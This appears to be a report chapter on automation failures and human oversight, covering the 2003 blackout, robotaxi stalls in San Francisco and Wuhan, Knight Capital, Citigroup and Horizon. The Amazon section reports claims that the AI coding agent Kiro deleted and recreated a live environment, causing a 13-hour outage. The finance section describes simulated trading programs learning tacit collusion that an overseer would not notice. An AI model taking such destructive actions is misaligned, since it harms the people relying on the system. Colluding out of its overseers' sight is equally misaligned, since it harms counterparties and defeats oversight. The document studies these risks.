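People outside the control room could see that something was wrong. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy three times between 14:35 and 15:45 about a line the two companies shared. When AEP reported that this line had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant, because nothing on FirstEnergy's own system matched it. A nuclear plant also called. The regional coordinator, MISO, received signals from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each signal belonged to, and they missed them. The absence of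 an alarm misled FirstEnergy's operators, and a missing alarm is harder to question than a false one. They trusted their screens despite good evidence that the screens were wrong, which is the stronger of the two forms of automation bias described earlier.

The grid's tight coupling allowed local faults to spread. Three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load when they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After a fourth line failed at 16:06, the collapse spread across the region in about six minutes, far too fast for people in several control rooms to agree on a response. They could have acted only in the 112 minutes before the fourth line failed, and the alarm failure went unreported for the first 88 minutes.

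By 15:42, completely restarting FirstEnergy's control system had become risky. Staff discussed a restart but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information until the restart finished. The company and the software's supplier later concluded that only a complete restart would have fixed the fault. If staff had noticed the fault at 14:20, when all the major lines were working, restarting would have been much safer.

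The software was a commercial product, in service since 1995, that followed written rules and was not a learned system. But any system that reports only trouble has the same weakness, because an operator can't tell whether silence means that all is well or that the system has stopped. With a learned fault detector, silence can also mean that the detector is running normally but has missed a fault unlike those in its training data.

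A company can detect a stalled alarm program by sending it a test event every minute and checking that an alarm appears. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy had no way of checking whether its alarm program was working. If the program were a learned detector, repeating one test event would show only that it still detects that event. The company would also have to replay many different past faults, and even then it wouldn't know how the detector would handle a new kind.

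The European Commission's draft guidelines leave outage-warning tools out of the high-risk category, and the 2003 blackout is a good argument against doing so. FirstEnergy's alarm program didn't cause the tree contacts that took out three local lines, but its failure to alert operators helped turn those faults into a regional blackout.

NERC refused to list the failed alarm program or the trees as causes. It blamed the people and organisations whose decisions had allowed both problems, which it considered preventable. The task force agreed that the blackout was preventable, and its first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, as they now are. These findings are hard to reconcile with Perrow's view that such accidents are bound to happen. He could answer that anyone can list the preventable faults afterwards, while the operators had no way of knowing that a stalled program,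 a restart that seemed to work and three tall trees would coincide. He would be right about the combination, but FirstEnergy only needed to know that its alarms had stopped, and its IT staff could have phoned the operators at 14:54 to tell them.

### Cars that waited for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

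In a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) said that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to rise far above their usual number and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 PM.

At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category the CPUC reserves for cars that can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic or erratic driving by other people.

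This invented example shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars each need confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. Without delays, they would make 4,800 requests an hour, but 40 staff taking one minute over each can answer only 2,400. A waiting car can't ask again, so the backlog levels off, with each car getting an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other ten, so about 400 cars are blocking the road at any moment.

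On an ordinary day, if each car sent one request an hour, at a different time from the others, the same 40 people would be busy for only a third of their shift. A company that set its staffing by ordinary days would think it had plenty of people. The calculation fails in a power cut because the cars all meet dark signals during the same few hours. The power cut also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had started to bring cars back to its depot at about 3 PM.

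Waymo's driving software relies on learned models, but the bottleneck was a queue for human attention, which could have formed with any software that waits for approval. Stopping is sensible for one car that is unsure what to do but a poor choice for hundreds of cars in the same streets during an emergency, and a company would not discover this by testing one car at a time.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that city staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not remove the cars that were already stuck.

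One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters responding to the substation fire itself. The city needed Waymo's hotline for first responders to get the cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a hearing in March and blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars that had left them stationary.

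The harm Waymo's cars did is hard to measure because, as SFMTA acknowledges, the city can't always separate their effects from those of the power cut, and its staff were too busy to record every incident. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, and its dispatch records show three in which Waymo cars got in the way. The city is more worried about what a larger fleet would do after an earthquake. It wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

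Waymo sees less need for new rules. It told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address, and that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. In its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars had crossed that day.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask humans for help less often. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they make fewer requests, and it has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. In the invented example, cutting each car's requests from six an hour to three would let the 40 staff keep up. Otherwise, the company would need to employ another 40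 people, who would have little to do on most days.

This seems reasonable if the cars nearly always judge dark junctions correctly. But it removes a check when the streets are most chaotic, and whether that matters depends on how often remote staff had been telling cars not to go. The city also can't do the queue calculation with real numbers, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

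On 14 August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that staff first asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco power cut. Staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, and the CPUC handles wider policy in the separate proceeding where Waymo and San Francisco had filed their comments. Each office had a reason for its limits, but the CPUC approved the expansion before that proceeding had settled what a large fleet should have to do in a blackout.

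### What is known about Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped and nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

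The police blamed a "system failure", which could describe almost any fault. One passenger told a Chinese newspaper that customer service had called it a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The article gives no source, so this remains unconfirmed. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

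So many cars stopped in Wuhan on the same evening that they very probably shared a cause, which would make this a common-mode failure. The shared part could have been a network, a server, a software update or a learned model. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, the learned driving software may have worked perfectly in every car. The mistake would then be a design that gave them no better option than stopping in traffic.

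Regulators acted without a public explanation. In April, officials from three national agencies met representatives of cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. China also stopped issuing permits. Companies could keep running their existing cars, except for Baidu in Wuhan, but couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or move into new cities.

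The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August, people in some outlying parts of Wuhan could order Apollo Go cars again.

The freeze limited how many cars a similar fault could affect, which makes sense when nobody knows what the fault is. It did less to prevent such a fault, because other companies already had fleets on the road and, unless regulators shared the findings privately, couldn't check their own systems for whatever had gone wrong at Baidu.

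A draft national standard may achieve more. According to 凤凰网科技, it would require a self-driving system to choose a reasonable course of action using its own onboard equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would help whether the connection breaks, as may have happened in Wuhan, or remote staff are too busy, as in San Francisco. It would also mean relying more on the car's learned system when no person can check it. That may be unavoidable for a moving vehicle, because a fallback that needs a phone connection can fail when the connection is lost.

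### Did an AI tool cause Amazon's outage?

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that the Financial Times linked the outage to an AI tool the following February, and that Amazon denied AI was the cause.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to a system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon employees said it was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools. A senior Amazon Web Services employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

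Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had given a role too much access. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

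These accounts conflict less than they appear to. In its public reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. The outage seems to have required both a role with too much access and a decision to delete a live system, and each side emphasises one of these causes.

Amazon is right that the excess access was a human mistake and would have been dangerous in anyone's hands, but how dangerous it is depends on who or what has the access. Suppose engineers with such a role wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 changes, and an AI agent does so once in 1,000. The same misconfigured role is then ten times as dangerous with the agent, a difference left out when the incident is called "user error". If the agent makes this mistake no more often than the engineers, Amazon's description is fair. Settling the argument would require error rates for both from comparable work.

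Kiro is a learned system that runs on large language models. By default it asks for authorisation before it acts, although users can configure which actions it may take, according to an AWS spokesperson in Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026). If the Financial Times' sources are right, this form of human oversight didn't prevent the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A second person may well catch an over-broad role or a reckless change, whether a person or an agent proposed it, but agents can propose changes much faster than people can review them.

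The dispute also affects statistics on AI failures. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system. The entry's text is AI-generated and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed the tool to make changes. Incident counts based on such entries will include some disputed cases as if they were settled.

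A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's retail business. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

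The December outage stayed small, whatever its cause. AWS divides its cloud into separate regions, so a deleted environment in one did not disrupt the other 38. This separation protects organisations much less when many of them depend on the same region. In October 2025, automated processes in a database fell out of sync in AWS's largest region, according to Capacity. That failure, which Amazon did not attribute to AI, disrupted Reddit, Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and Lloyds Bank on the same day.

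## How has reliance on automated systems turned small faults into large losses in finance?

Regulators and courts have published detailed accounts of automated failures in finance, sometimes accurate to the second. Most of these failures involved software that followed written rules. Among the best-known cases, only the home-buying business of Zillow, an American property company, depended on a learned system. The others are relevant because staff can miss warnings or work without firm limits with any kind of software.

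### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

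Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. After that change, if Power Peg ran, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

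In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in place of Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the flag still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight could have found the fault before trading began. From 8:01 AM, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders without limit. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

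Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began running Power Peg as well. If the orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share mishandled rose from one in eight to all. A complete rollback would have also removed the flag from incoming orders. A bank that reinstalls an old credit model without its old inputs makes the same kind of mistake.

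A control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it could have contained the fault before Knight understood it, but Knight had no such control. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the combined total would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

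The SEC's rule on automatic trading limits already applied to Knight. The firm had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but didn't look for others like it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

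### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a fault inside one firm. In the flash crash two years earlier, programs that were each working as intended drove prices down together.

According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 PM that day, when traders were already nervous. The contracts, called E-minis, track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The investor's program followed a simple written rule to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

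Volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but that afternoon it wasn't. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. There were few other buyers, so they sold them to each other. Each resale counted as volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900, or 9%, in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the following minute, even though no new buyers have appeared. In one 14-second stretch of the actual crash, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

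At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the exchange, designed to stop cascades of falling prices, halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. During the pause there was no new volume to speed up the selling program, and buyers had time to place orders. CME Group, which runs the exchange, later testified that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading resumed.

Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

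The causes are still disputed. The investor sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, which suggests that its selling alone can't explain the fall. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The selling program was not a learned system. The high-frequency traders' programs were secret, and some may have had learned parts, but the loop needed only programs that reacted to one another faster than people could.

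### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader using conventional software at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the broker £27.8 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the broker's controls.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the order's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. A box that should have shown this value depended on a data feed that wasn't working, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million for a sale, so carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

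A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click, without reading the list. One of them should have shown the total value of the basket, but showed only a message that the figure was unavailable because market data was missing. A final window showed that about $196 billion of the basket was still going ahead, and the trader clicked "OK".

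| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | Not given | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
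| Actually sold | 283, nearly all in part | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks that worked cancelled any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, well below the $2 billion limit, even though their total was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price moved too far, had been loosened from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed.

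The people monitoring for errors didn't catch this one. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were phoning colleagues and checking the news to find out why European markets were falling. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the order was cancelled, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

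The trader found the mistake about 14 minutes after making it, on a separate screen that showed the desk's overall risk. The screen should have shown holdings of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a growing $800 million bet against the market. It was useful because it gave one number that the trader could compare with the expected figure. The 711 warnings contained far more information, but they didn't show the one important fact, the size of the whole order, where the trader would see it.

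Citigroup lost $48 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million, partly because supervisors and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly flagged weaknesses in its trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion block on whole baskets and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. Both controls would work the same way if a machine-learning system had produced the order.

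### Zillow's price model

Zillow runs property websites and is known for the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. Zillow had to predict what each home would sell for some months later. By 2021 the Zestimate was a neural network, a system that learns from data.

Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and cut its workforce by about a quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".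 Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so forecasting errors were accumulating faster than sales could reveal them.

A home-buying company can lose money even if its pricing model's errors cancel out. Suppose it makes offers on 100 homes, each worth $300,000, and the model sets half the offers 5% too high and half 5% too low. Owners often know roughly what their home is worth, so 80% of those with a high offer accept, and only 20% of those with a low one. The company buys 40 homes at $315,000 and 10 at $285,000, paying an average of $309,000, or 3% too much. It could have noticed this from the acceptance rate, which rises when offers are too generous.

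Press accounts suggest that this signal was visible. According to Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021), an employee told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%, and that "no one pumped the brakes."

People once had more say over the prices Zillow offered for homes. In the early days, according to BloombergQuint, local estate agents estimated their own price to compare with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal report (Parker and Putzier, 2021), traces the change to spring 2021, when executives saw that the business was making too much money on each home, a sign that its offers were too low to win enough sales.

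Investors suing Zillow give a more specific account. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarises their allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial. The investors say that a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to help Zillow catch up with its rivals, let purchasing managers add up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. The number of homes bought more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. The *Zillow Amended Complaint* accuses the company of praising its pricing model to investors after deciding to override it.

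If this is right, the usual account, that the company trusted its algorithm too much, is only half true. An analyst who thought a home was overpriced might take 3% off, and a manager might then add 7%. The analyst would still have had a formal role but much less power over the price. The people with real power to override used it on large numbers of homes at once to try to meet a sales target, unlike a loan officer who overrides one decision after reading the file.

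The figures partly support the investors' account. The write-downs came to as much as $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each. Bloomberg reported at the time that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, and 7% of that is $28,000. Adding 7% to every offer could therefore account for most of the loss. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and nobody outside the company knows the average. The investors also blame cuts in what Zillow paid contractors, which left it with a backlog of unrepaired homes as the market cooled.

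A trial could settle some of this, and one is listed for September 2027 in Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. An appeals court let the investors continue suing as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025), but Zillow asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to overturn that ruling (Real Estate News, 2026).

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

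The slowest of these failures did the most harm to individuals. From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, accounting software from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon followed written rules rather than learning from data. Its faults sometimes made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches were contractually responsible for losses, and many covered the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. The Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting.

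The retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of the public inquiry's report in July 2025. He found that courts had convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The law of evidence made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this rule because it considered the rule impractical and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

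The rule is modest in theory, because once a defendant produces evidence that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was reliable. But sub-postmasters saw only the shortfall on their screens. Fujitsu held the error logs and the list of known faults, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Defendants needed these records to raise a doubt, but often couldn't get them without first giving the court a reason to order their release.

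Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 he represented himself in the High Court because he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost, was ordered to pay about £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her 2010 criminal trial that Horizon was at fault. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

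The legal position changed only when 555 sub-postmasters sued together and could afford experts. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute without reviewing each case, which was very unusual.

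Compensation has also been slow. By June 2025 the government had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 people, a quarter of a century after the first prosecutions. People with quashed convictions can accept £600,000 or have their losses assessed, which takes longer. Some claimants died before receiving anything.

The 2024 Act did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it, and suggested excluding routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any reform. The consultation closed that April, and the presumption remained in force at the end of 2025. One proposal, from a group of lawyers and computer scientists, would require anyone relying on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults and change history at the start. This seems fair, since the system's owner already has these documents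 and the defendant can't get them any other way.

The presumption suits learned systems even less than it suited Horizon. When Horizon reported a false shortfall, it had a bug that an engineer with the logs could find. A learned fraud detector can flag an innocent person while working properly, because some errors are normal for it. Suppose 20 people are stealing in a network of 10,000 branches. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the honest branches is right about 99% of branches, yet about 100 of the roughly 120 people it flags are innocent. A court would therefore need to ask how often the system is wrong about people like the defendant, as well as whether it was working properly.

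### When many firms use similar models

Each of these failures began in one organisation or with one large order. Regulators also worry about a common-mode failure, in which many firms relying on similar models go wrong for the same reason.

The models could be similar because firms buy them from the same supplier, train them on the same data or copy whichever method has been most profitable. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. Similar models tend to recommend similar trades, so firms end up holding the same assets. If one firm has to sell, prices fall for the others. The risk limits that protect each of those firms may then force it to sell too, which adds to the pressure on the rest.

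Something similar happened in August 2007, when a number of hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost large sums over three days, while the stock market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed a typical strategy of this kind and found that it lost nearly 7% in those three days and regained most of the loss on the fourth. They concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. They could only infer this, because the funds kept their positions secret. Many of the models had been fitted to past data, so they were simple learned systems.

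Shared models can also harm borrowers. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 8,000 is refused by all three. If the banks use the same model, one in 20 is refused by all three, and applying elsewhere doesn't help. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that when several firms switch to the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each firm used before.

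### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Learned systems might also damage a market by cooperating with each other. To see the temptation, suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. The table shows the first trader's profit.

| | Second trader buys 3,000 | Second trader buys 4,000 |
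|---|---|---|
| First trader buys 3,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| First trader buys 4,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

Each trader earns more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does, so when they compete they make $16,000 each. If both held back, they would make $18,000 each, at the expense of the people who sell to them. The price would also be less informative, because it would rise only $6 towards the true value instead of $8.

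Human traders who agreed to hold back would probably be breaking the law. In a 2025 working paper, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether programs would learn to do it without any agreement. They simulated a market in which several informed traders used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score, Q(s, a), for taking action a, such as an order of a certain size, in situation s. After each trade it updates the score:

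Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best score available there. The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest score but occasionally tries another.

The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned higher profits than they would have by competing. The researchers found two ways this happened. When other traders did little random trading, the programs learned to punish cheating. If the price showed that one of them had traded too aggressively, the others did the same for a while, which made cheating unprofitable.

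With more random trading, prices were too noisy to reveal a cheat, but profits stayed high because of a flaw in how the programs learned. When a large order lost a lot of money by chance, it got a low score. The program then stopped placing such orders and never learned that they were profitable on average. All the programs shared this bias, so they all kept their orders small. An overseer of any one program would have seen modest orders, steady profits and no messages to competitors.

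This evidence comes from a simulation. Such programs often need hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable setting to learn to collude, and real markets are rarely that stable. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. They found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted one. No comparable study has found learned trading systems colluding in a real financial market.

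### What central banks expect

Central banks mostly describe risks they expect to grow, with a few early observations. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, far more often than other actively managed share funds. They also traded more during the market panic of March 2020, which could mean they were selling together. But these funds are small, and heavy trading in a panic isn't unique to them.

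In April 2025, the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned that wider use of a few AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it. That would be the market equivalent of the simulated collusion, but so far it is only a projection.

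Some evidence suggests that large language models could make some bubbles less likely. In a 2025 study for the Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave the models a trading task from earlier experiments on herding, in which people often copy others and ignore their own information. The models copied others less than human professionals had, although the researchers could induce herding by telling the models to maximise profit. The result is also less reassuring if every firm uses the same model, because the firms may then make the same trades without copying each other.

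Supervisors can't yet tell how similar firms' models are. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. A bank that tests its own model for errors can't find out alone how many competitors would make the same error on the same day.

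## What makes human oversight more effective, and how far should the law rely on it?

Citigroup's error showed that an overseer may need one useful figure more than hundreds of warnings. Researchers have tested several ways of arranging overseers' work so that they catch more errors. The results also matter to legislators, because a law that relies on human oversight protects people only as well as the overseers perform.

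### Deciding before the answer appears

A loan officer who records a decision before seeing the model's score can't anchor on that score. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think when they might otherwise just accept the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on online participants choosing low-carbohydrate substitutes for meal ingredients. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, they followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make performance worse.

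Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's advice. They failed particularly with participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking, and a bank can't assume it has no such officers.

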